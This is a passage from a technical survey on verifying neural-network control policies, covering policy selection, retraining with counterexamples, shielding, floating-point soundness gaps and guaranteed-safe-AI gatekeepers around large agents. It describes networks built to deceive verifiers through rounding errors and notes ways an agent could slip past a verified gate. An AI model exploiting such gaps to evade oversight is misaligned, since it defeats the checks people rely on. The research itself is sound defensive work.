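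*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) estimates the regions where a trained policy behaves unsafely and uses them while the robot is moving. A filter changes the policy's action as little as possible when the robot gets too close to an obstacle. On a real Turtlebot 3, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to 0 and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%, averaged over ten runs. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence, since a robot that collided in a quarter of its runs would complete ten without a collision about 6% of the time.

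Their maps of unsafe regions also include places where the policy barely moves the robot forward, some of which have no visible obstacle. The filter helped robots get out of these places, but it can't give them navigation skills that the policy lacks.

For recurrent policies, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* estimates the share of possible histories after which a robot in a grid world chooses an action that leads to a collision. The method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

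1. During training, record the positions the robot reaches and the contents of its memory at each one.
2. Train a classifier to recognize which memory contents can occur at which position.
3. Generate random memory contents and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of these and count the unsafe actions.

The table compares its estimates with a slower method that doesn't rely on sampling, and with sampling that skips the classifier:

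| Grid | Slower method | RNN-ProVe, with 99% confidence | Sampling without the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 1.44%, in 223 seconds | 1.42% ± 1.00 | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01%, in 1,051 seconds | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 4.94% |

Each estimate took about 0.02 seconds once the classifier was ready. Impossible memory contents can be very misleading, as the last column shows. In the smallest grid, they raise the apparent rate of unsafe actions from about 1% to 24%. A k-induction query has the same problem when it starts in a state the system never reaches.

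The margin for the largest grid is wider than the estimate, so the true share could be anything from 0 to 3.4%. All the margins assume that the classifier is as accurate on random memory contents as on its test data. The percentages also weight every sampled memory equally, so a common history counts no more than a rare one. RNN-ProVe currently works only with discrete positions and observations, whereas the Turtlebot's lidar readings are continuous.

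## Using verification to choose and retrain policies

Training the same network design with different random seeds usually gives different policies, because the seed determines the initial weights and the random choices during training. Two such policies can earn the same reward and still act differently in situations that rarely came up in training. A designer can therefore train many policies and use a solver to discard the bad ones. If none is good enough, the solver's counterexamples can guide further training, or a fallback can take over wherever the policy is unsafe.

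### Discarding policies that violate a property

The simplest way to select policies is to check every candidate against the same properties and keep those that pass. The queries can cover one decision or several, as in the navigation study, where only two of the 780 candidates passed every check.

Sometimes no candidate policy passes verification. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on Particle World, a task in which an agent must cross a flat area to a target while avoiding obstacles. They picked the five best and saw no collisions in 100 random trials. The solver still found inputs that make each of the five behave unsafely.

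In further runs without any safeguard, the five policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these rates are per episode, even the worst policy would more likely than not complete 100 trials without a collision.

### Measuring disagreement

Selecting a policy by checking a property only works if someone can specify that property. In congestion control, the right change in sending rate is obvious in a few extreme situations but debatable in most others. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) instead compare the policies with each other. They hypothesize that policies that handle new inputs well make similar decisions, while bad policies make different mistakes.

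Consider two small networks:

N₁(x) = ReLU(x) and N₂(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

Both output x for every input between 0 and 1, so they would earn the same reward if training never left that range. At x = 3, the first outputs 3 and the second outputs −1.

To find the largest difference over a chosen region, Amir and colleagues join the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both. The solver then looks for an input on which the outputs differ by at least α, and a binary search adjusts α. With inputs between 0 and 3 and a starting interval of 0 to 16 for α, the solver returns UNSAT for α = 8, SAT for 4, UNSAT for 6 and UNSAT for 5. The largest difference is therefore at least 4 and less than 5.

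Each query of this kind covers a single decision. Like an unrolled query with k = 2, it contains two networks, but they have different weights and receive the same input, so the query needs no transition relation.

A large difference does not reveal which of the two policies is wrong. The method therefore compares every pair in a larger group and gives each policy a disagreement score, the average of its largest differences from the others. It drops the quarter of the policies with the highest scores, recalculates the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal. Here is an example with four policies:

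| Policy | Difference from A | From B | From C | From D | Score | Score without D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 10 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 10 | – | 9.0 | – |

The recalculation matters because most of the disagreement in the first three scores comes from D.

### Results on three control tasks

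Amir and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole, Aurora and Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley to a flag. For each experiment they took 16 policies that all earned high rewards under the training conditions. They then defined a wider range of inputs, ran the selection, and simulated all 16 policies under new conditions to find out which ones really coped:

| Task | New conditions | Policies that coped | Policies kept | Bad policies kept |
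| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | Platform extends to 10 from the centre instead of 2.4 | 5 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Car starts with a high backward speed, and the flag is further away | 12 of 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Aurora, short training episodes | First sending rate is 2 to 8 times the link's capacity instead of 0.3 to 1.5 | 7 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Aurora, long training episodes | Same | 11 of 16 | 4 | 0 |

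The method removed every bad policy, but in three of the four experiments it also removed more than half of the good ones. Losing good policies matters little if the designer needs only one. Reward in training was a poor predictor of performance under new conditions. The Aurora policy that did best under the new conditions had earned less reward in training than another policy.

The study required a lot of computation. Its extended version, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), reports 24,000 queries for Aurora and 48,000 for cart-pole. All the cart-pole queries and all but 12 of the Aurora queries finished within 12 hours.

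The measure of difference for cart-pole and Mountain Car considers only inputs for which both policies push in the same direction or at least one does not push. Amir and colleagues justify it by noting that good and bad policies may push in opposite directions. This is odd, because the measure leaves out those inputs, although the selection still worked.

They also tried two methods that need less computation than the solver to find the largest differences, and the solver's advantage over them depended on the task. On the Aurora policies with short training episodes, an iterative gradient attack found the same value as the solver for 104 of the 120 pairs, and repeatedly dropping the worst quarter of the policies still left only good ones. On the other two tasks, attacks always left at least one bad policy. Random sampling with 1,000 inputs selected the same three cart-pole policies as the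 solver, but it sometimes kept bad policies on Mountain Car and Aurora.

### When good policies are scarce

The hypothesis does not require good policies to be in the majority. On cart-pole, 11 of the 16 were bad, but they also disagreed with each other. To see how far this goes, Amir and colleagues kept the four bad Mountain Car policies and removed some of the good ones, trying every combination. They also tested a second rule, which sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbours and drops every policy above it. The table gives the chance that a policy picked at random is good:

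| Good policies | Bad policies | Before selection | Dropping the worst quarter | Dropping above the largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 54% | 63% |

Selection improved the odds of choosing a good policy every time, but it did not always remove every bad one. With four good and four bad policies, the first rule left at least one bad policy in 372 of 495 combinations, and the second rule did so in 120.

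A more basic problem is that the policies may all learn the same mistake, because they have the same design, reward and training conditions. For example, all 260 navigation policies trained with DDQN could get stuck alternating between left and right turns. If they did so in the same situations, comparing them would reveal no disagreement there.

Good policies can also differ a lot from each other. Among the Aurora policies that the method dropped after short training episodes, the largest difference averaged 20.7 for pairs of good policies and 26.2 for pairs of bad ones. The averages were much further apart after long training episodes, at 9.3 and 25.3.

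"Good" here means a high average reward in simulation, so a policy that survives may still violate a property such as immediate decrease. A designer who can state such properties would have to check them separately.

### Checks during training

Eliyahu and colleagues suggest using a list of properties as an acceptance test to decide when training may stop. They tried this by repeatedly checking Aurora and Pensieve during training. Most of these checks cover sequences of decisions.

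The properties that held at the end of training had begun to hold early, while Aurora's other two never held. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward functions penalize a few situations heavily and give agents little reason to learn the rest. If so, a designer who sees the same property fail after every episode should change the reward instead of training longer.

One training run per system cannot establish a general pattern, and the later studies of robot navigation and Pensieve found that properties can also disappear with more training. The last version may not be the best, so it makes sense to save intermediate versions and check each one.

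### Turning violations into training signals

Counterexamples can also change what the network learns. Eliyahu and colleagues propose adding them to the training data but leave the experiment to future work. This is easy with a classifier, because the designer can label the input correctly. In reinforcement learning a state has no label, so the designer has to start training episodes from it or change the reward there. Yang and colleagues also object that a slow query yields only one counterexample, which teaches the policy little.

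Their tool, Reintrainer, uses a penalty that applies to every violation during training. It repeats three stages:

1. Train for several epochs, and adjust the reward at each step according to how badly the action violates the property or how well it satisfies it.
2. Verify the property. If the solver proves it and training has converged, stop.
3. If not, measure how far the policy is from satisfying the property and how sensitive its output is to each input, then use both to set the penalties for the next round.

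The penalty grows with the distance from the edge of the region where the property applies. Suppose a car must not accelerate when its speed is between 4 and 8, and the network is equally sensitive at both ends of that range. The middle is then 6, and the distance for a speed v is

(v − 4)/(6 − 4) if v is between 4 and 6, and (8 − v)/(8 − 6) if v is between 6 and 8.

Accelerating at a speed of 6 gives a distance of 1, while accelerating at 4.5 or 7.5 gives 0.25, so the penalty is a quarter as large. If the output were three times more sensitive at the upper end than at the lower end, Reintrainer would move the middle from 6 to 7. When there are several inputs, it combines their distances and gives more weight to the inputs that affect the output more.

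Reintrainer measures how far the policy is from the requirement using the breakpoint search in Reinfier, the tool that rechecked Aurora. Suppose the output must be above 0 whenever the input is positive. If the solver can prove only that the output stays above −5, the gap is 5. If it can prove −2 after another round, the gap has fallen to 2. A plain SAT answer would not show this improvement. For properties that span several steps, Reintrainer also applies part of the penalty to the steps that led to the violation.

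Yang and colleagues state that their penalties do not change which policy is optimal. If the policy with the highest reward violates the property, such penalties therefore cannot make a compliant policy optimal. They can help when training has settled on a poor policy, or when several policies earn the same reward and only some satisfy the property.

### Trainify and the six-task comparison

Trainify, developed by Jin and colleagues (2022), divides the state space into regions, called abstract states, and gives the policy network the region instead of the exact state. All states in a region therefore lead to the same action. If verification finds a counterexample, Trainify splits regions and trains again. For example, an action may be safe at position 0.2 and unsafe at 0.9. A policy that receives only the region from 0 to 1 must take the same action at both positions. Splitting the region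 at 0.5 allows it to take different actions.

Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with Trainify and with ordinary training on six tasks. The first three properties in the table concern a single decision, and the last three concern whole runs. Each cell gives the average reward over 100 episodes and the solver's verdict:

| Task | Property | Ordinary training | Trainify | Reintrainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
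| Mountain Car | Do not push left when moving right at high speed at the bottom | −103.8, fails | −103.8, fails | −101.9, holds |
| Cart-pole | Push right when moving right near the left edge with the pole leaning far right | 500, fails | 500, fails | 500, holds |
| Pendulum | Do not apply a large torque near the upright position | −142.9, holds | −328.9, holds | −132.9, holds |
| B1, a nonlinear system | Always reach the target eventually | −122.0, holds | −122.0, holds | −119.1, holds |
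| B2, a nonlinear system | Always reach the target eventually | −20.9, holds | −23.7, holds | −20.8, holds |
| TORA | Always stay in the safe region | −50, fails | −50, fails | −50, holds |

The TORA results were the same for two sizes of network. Reintrainer satisfied all six properties without lowering average reward, but ordinary training had already satisfied three of them, so Reintrainer improved on it only for the other three. On cart-pole and TORA, all three methods earned exactly the same reward, and only verification showed which policies met the requirement.

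Two of the six tasks are ties, and the differences from ordinary training are small on the other four, so Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that Reintrainer significantly outperforms the alternatives in all cases. The averages also describe only the final policies, so they do not show how much the result would vary with the random seed.

Trainify satisfied the same three properties as ordinary training and earned much less reward on the pendulum. This comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing tool. They attribute Trainify's failures to the lack of any mechanism that discourages unwanted actions. They ran Trainify with its original settings and, on the first three tasks, also with the settings they had tuned for ordinary training, but it passed the same checks either way.

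### Several properties at once

Each task in this comparison has only one property, so the experiment cannot show whether a repair damages something else. For example, subtracting 1 from every output of Aurora would turn an output of 0 under heavy loss into a decrease, as required. But it would also turn an output of 0.5 on an idle link into a decrease, and the controller might never speed up.

The navigation results show the same tension, since nearly all the policies that passed the collision checks could turn on the spot forever. That study selected policies instead of repairing them, but training with a penalty only for collisions could push policies towards the same behaviour.

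The designer has to verify every property again after each round of training, because a proof for the old weights does not apply to the new ones. For a property like Aurora's eventual decrease, this could add hours per round.

A policy that passes may still fail in situations the checks do not cover. For example, the real robot that He and colleagues tested still had collisions, although almost every state passed the one-step check.

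### A shield for the unsafe regions

If retraining does not remove every violation, a second program, called a shield, can check each action before the agent carries it out and replace any that would break the requirement. On Particle World, a shield reduced the collision rate of all five policies to zero. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40.

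Verification-guided shielding turns the shield off wherever the solver has proved the policy safe. Corsi and colleagues find these regions in three steps:

1. Split the input space and test random points in each part. If no point violates the property, treat the part as probably safe. Otherwise split it further or mark it unsafe.
2. Use Marabou to check the parts that seem safe. If it finds a counterexample, mark that part unsafe too.
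3. Merge neighbouring unsafe parts into fewer, larger ones, so that the agent can quickly look up whether its current input lies in one of them.

Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe parts before merging. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, so the shield runs more often than necessary, which takes extra time. Treating an unsafe input as safe would break the guarantee, but the Marabou check rules this out.

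The table gives the ranges for five policies per task, with computing times relative to a policy without a shield:

| Task | Time with the shield always on | Share of steps with the guided shield on | Time with the guided shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Robot navigation without a map | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

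Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per Particle World policy on a cluster with 160 processors, but it has to run only once. For robot navigation, the team skipped the Marabou check to save time. The guarantee there is only probabilistic, because an unsafe input may lie between the sampled points.

The shield also needs a correct model of how actions lead to violations, and the safe action it picks may not be the best available. A shield that only prevents collisions would not stop a robot from turning on the spot forever, because each turn is safe.

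## What a proof about a small policy establishes

A policy may pass verification at the first attempt, after retraining, or only with a shield around it. In each case the solver has proved a statement about one network, one model of the environment, one property and one horizon:

for all x₁, …, xₖ: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ⇒ φ(x₁, …, xₖ)

Here φ is the property, and T contains both the network and the environment model. The statement is an implication, so if a real run starts outside I or breaks T at some step, the proof doesn't cover what follows.

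Aurora's no-freezing result is an example:

| Part | What whiRL checked | What could go wrong in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | A version of Aurora retrained with ReLUs | The deployed network has other weights |
| Environment | The history shifts by one entry, and the new entry is free | The software loses a measurement, so the history doesn't shift properly |
| Property | The rate never stays exactly the same forever in excellent conditions | The rate changes, but by a uselessly small amount |
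| Horizon | k up to 10 | A longer cycle exists |

### When a correct proof stops applying

The proof holds for only one set of weights. In the water tank, the policy ReLU(x − 0.5) keeps the level below 1. If further training changes the bias from −0.5 to −0.65, the level can rise from 0 to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.05.

A designer can build in some tolerance by making the bias a variable between −0.59 and −0.5. The network only adds the bias, so the query stays piecewise linear, and an UNSAT answer applies to every value in that range. Uncertain weights are harder to handle because the network multiplies them by neuron values that are also unknown. According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of NNV can analyse weight changes.

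A network can also change without training, for example when deployment software stores its weights with fewer digits. Eliyahu and colleagues converted DeepRM from one machine-learning library to another before checking it, so their results depend on that conversion.

The direction of an error in T determines which answers remain valid, but T omits some events entirely. Some lidars report a distance of 0 when a beam doesn't return. The robot navigation queries assume that at least six of the seven readings are 20 cm or more, so two lost beams would violate that assumption. Because T is an explicit formula, a small program could check each observed transition against it and hand control to a fallback when one doesn't fit. A mismatch would mean that the proof no longer applies, but the program might detect it too late to prevent harm.

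A property can fail to rule out a harm even when everyone agrees on the formula. None of Aurora's four properties covers other senders, so a controller could satisfy all four and still take most of the bandwidth on a shared link. The designer couldn't forbid this using Aurora's 30 inputs alone, because none of them measures other senders' traffic.

The horizon may be short in real time. If Aurora made a decision every 50 milliseconds, ten decisions would take half a second. k-induction, invariants and certificates remove this limit, but T must then hold at every step of an endless run. If the environment had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking T at each step, T would have only a 37% chance of holding throughout a run of 10,000 steps.

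### Rounding errors

Most solvers reason about real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) uses floating-point errors to construct adversarial images that contradict a verifier's claims. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that bounding the output a deployed computer will actually produce is much harder than correctly bounding the network's exact output. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and exploit the difference between the two outputs, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

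These networks were designed to deceive, and I see no reason to expect the same behaviour from an honestly trained policy with 48 ReLUs.

For such a policy, the designer can require a margin, such as an output below −0.001 instead of below 0. A margin offers little protection against a network built to turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* also suggests quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

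Rounding already affects competition results. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing an error of 0.000001. The table counts wrong answers, including missing counterexamples:

| Tool | No tolerance | Small tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
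| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For each of these tools, the number of accepted UNSAT answers fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose. The extra errors were therefore UNSAT answers that a borderline counterexample contradicted, and some may have been correct for the property as written. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had no wrong answers under either rule.

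The organizers changed the rule in 2026. A counterexample's input must now meet the constraints exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's UNSAT answer.

### Solver bugs and proof certificates

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. A bug in Agate, a new entrant in 2026, produced invalid counterexamples. Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is valid, but this check can't catch a wrong UNSAT answer, so the competition includes problems with known answers. One set encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as ReLU networks. Another, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a solver has no bugs.

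Marabou's proof certificates allow a separate check of each UNSAT answer. Each certificate is a tree whose branching points are case splits on ReLUs. Each leaf contains numbers that the checker uses to combine the remaining inequalities into a contradiction.

The tank gives a small example. Its next level is x − ReLU(x − 0.5) + d, where d is at most 0.4, and the query looks for a next level of at least 1. One split is enough:

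- If the ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0.5, so x + d is at most 0.9. The violation requires x + d ≥ 1.
- If the ReLU is active, 0.5 remains after draining, so the next level is 0.5 + d, again at most 0.9.

In both leaves, the checker adds up the inequalities and gets 1 ≤ 0.9. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the proof.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced these certificates after whiRL's experiments on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM. The certificates did not cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the query before it starts recording the proof. In later ACAS Xu tests by Wu and colleagues, the certificates had over 1.46 million leaves. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the leaves, and a trusted SMT solver handled the rest.

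That checker is itself a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents an alternative, Imarabou, written in a system that can also prove the checker correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the numbers as exact fractions, so users don't need to trust the solver or its rounding.

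Certificates can be very large because their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove facts that the solver learned but the proof doesn't use. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the solver's running time. This helps only a little with longer horizons. If proofs grew fourfold per step, as the running time of Aurora's slowest query roughly did, an 82% reduction would allow about one more step for the same proof size.

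Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, but the competition's 2026 rules still award points without them. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists Marabou among the 2024 entrants, but the tool did not compete in 2025 or 2026. Even a perfect proof certificate would not reveal an encoding error like the one in the Aurora studies.

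### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this general form for much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to T, the property and Marabou in whiRL. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, with over-approximation where feasible.

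A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation can also meet their definition, without a proof that a violation is impossible. Bacci and Parker's bounds on the probability of failure are therefore small examples of the same idea.

Nearly all the policies in the navigation study did well in training and then failed verification, which shows why such guarantees are attractive. A more capable agent will encounter many more situations than anyone can test. The assumptions behind a formal claim are also explicit enough for others to recheck, as Yang and colleagues did for Aurora.

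ARIA, a British research funding agency, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to pursue this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. Its plan includes a "gatekeeper" that checks what another AI system proposes to do.

The 2026 competition offers some evidence that AI can speed up verification work. Bak and Wehbe used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build a verifier called vibecheck in two months, and it came second. Certificates would be especially useful for a verifier built this way because users could check its answers without trusting its code.

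### Specifications and world models for capable agents

The first difficulty is defining harm. "The water level stays below 1" is an inequality over one variable, but nobody has a comparable formula for "do not help someone commit fraud", because following that rule depends on what the words mean and what the listener intends to do.

The world model may be harder still, for example for an agent that can send email and run programs. If T allows every possible human reaction, the solver will find a violation after almost any action, because someone may respond to a harmless message by doing something terrible. If T excludes such reactions, an UNSAT answer may be a false proof. The tank's inflow limit was too generous but still allowed a proof, and there may be no similar middle ground for an agent that deals with people.

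*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection by arguing that a world model need not describe the whole world, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. This is plausible for narrow tasks with known physics. For example, the queries in one competition benchmark check whether the operating settings that networks predict for a power grid could break the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance. Even there, the range of electricity demand in the queries does not exactly match physical laws.

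### How large the gap in size is

Neuron counts are awkward to compare across designs, so the table uses parameters (weights and biases):

| Network | Parameters | What the verification covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turtlebot navigation policy | 483 | Collisions after one decision, loops of up to 12 |
| Spacecraft docking policy and certificate | About 1,700 per stage | Docking, by checking single transitions |
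| Larger Pensieve network in diffRL | About 103,000 | Pairs of single decisions, with many timeouts |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Queries about changes to one pixel or up to all 150,528 input values |
| Kimi K2, a language model released in 2025 | About 1 trillion | No comparable proof |

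The VGGNet16 row lists a benchmark from the competition and doesn't show that any tool can solve it. The evidence is stronger for the classifiers with a few million parameters, because their proposers first removed the images for which simple bounds already gave a proof. Verifiers can therefore settle at least the easier queries at that size. Kimi K2 is about 260,000 times as large as the biggest of these classifiers and 7,000 times as large as VGGNet16.

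Parameter counts can also make a query look harder than it is. One competition network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of its weights are zero. Even networks trained to be easy to verify can make a solver run out of time. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. In one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, the wider network was more accurate (85.4% versus 83.5%), but more of its queries timed out (14.3% versus 6.6%).

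Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. The vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. By design, they have few layers and use a simpler substitute for one standard component. The queries allow each input value to change by at most 1/255, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

A language-model agent also generates its output in steps, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. Unrolling a 500-token answer would take 500 copies of the model, before the agent had used any tool or received a reply.

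### A small gate around a large agent

One reply to the size objection is to leave the large agent unverified and prove something about a small gate around it, which works like a shield. Let a be any action the agent might propose, and let A(x, a) hold if the gate allows it in state x. To show that allowed actions preserve an invariant, the solver looks for an exception:

∃ x, a, x′ : Inv(x) ∧ A(x, a) ∧ T(x, a, x′) ∧ ¬Inv(x′)

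This query omits the agent's network and lets the solver choose the action a freely, so an UNSAT result holds for any agent, however large or badly trained. The designer has to verify the gate's replacement actions in the same way.

Suppose an unknown agent decides how much water to drain from the tank. The gate accepts the decision if it would leave at most 0.5, and otherwise drains the tank to 0.5. If the inflow is at most 0.4, the level then never exceeds 0.9, whatever the agent does.

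The competition's safeNLP benchmark applies a related idea to text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts these lists into two classes. One version recognizes users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. The benchmark's proposers suggest using such verified networks as filters for larger systems.

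To build each query, the method generates variations of a sentence, uses a language model to convert them to points, and draws the smallest box that contains those points. The verifier then checks that the small network puts every point in the box in the right class. The proof doesn't cover the language model. A rewording that the method didn't generate may land outside the box, where the filter can fail.

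A gate therefore removes the large network from the query, but it still needs a specification and a world model, and it has to control every action that matters. The tank's gate would let the agent drain all the water, because its invariant only sets an upper limit on the water level. It also could not stop an agent that found a way to open the inflow pipe further.
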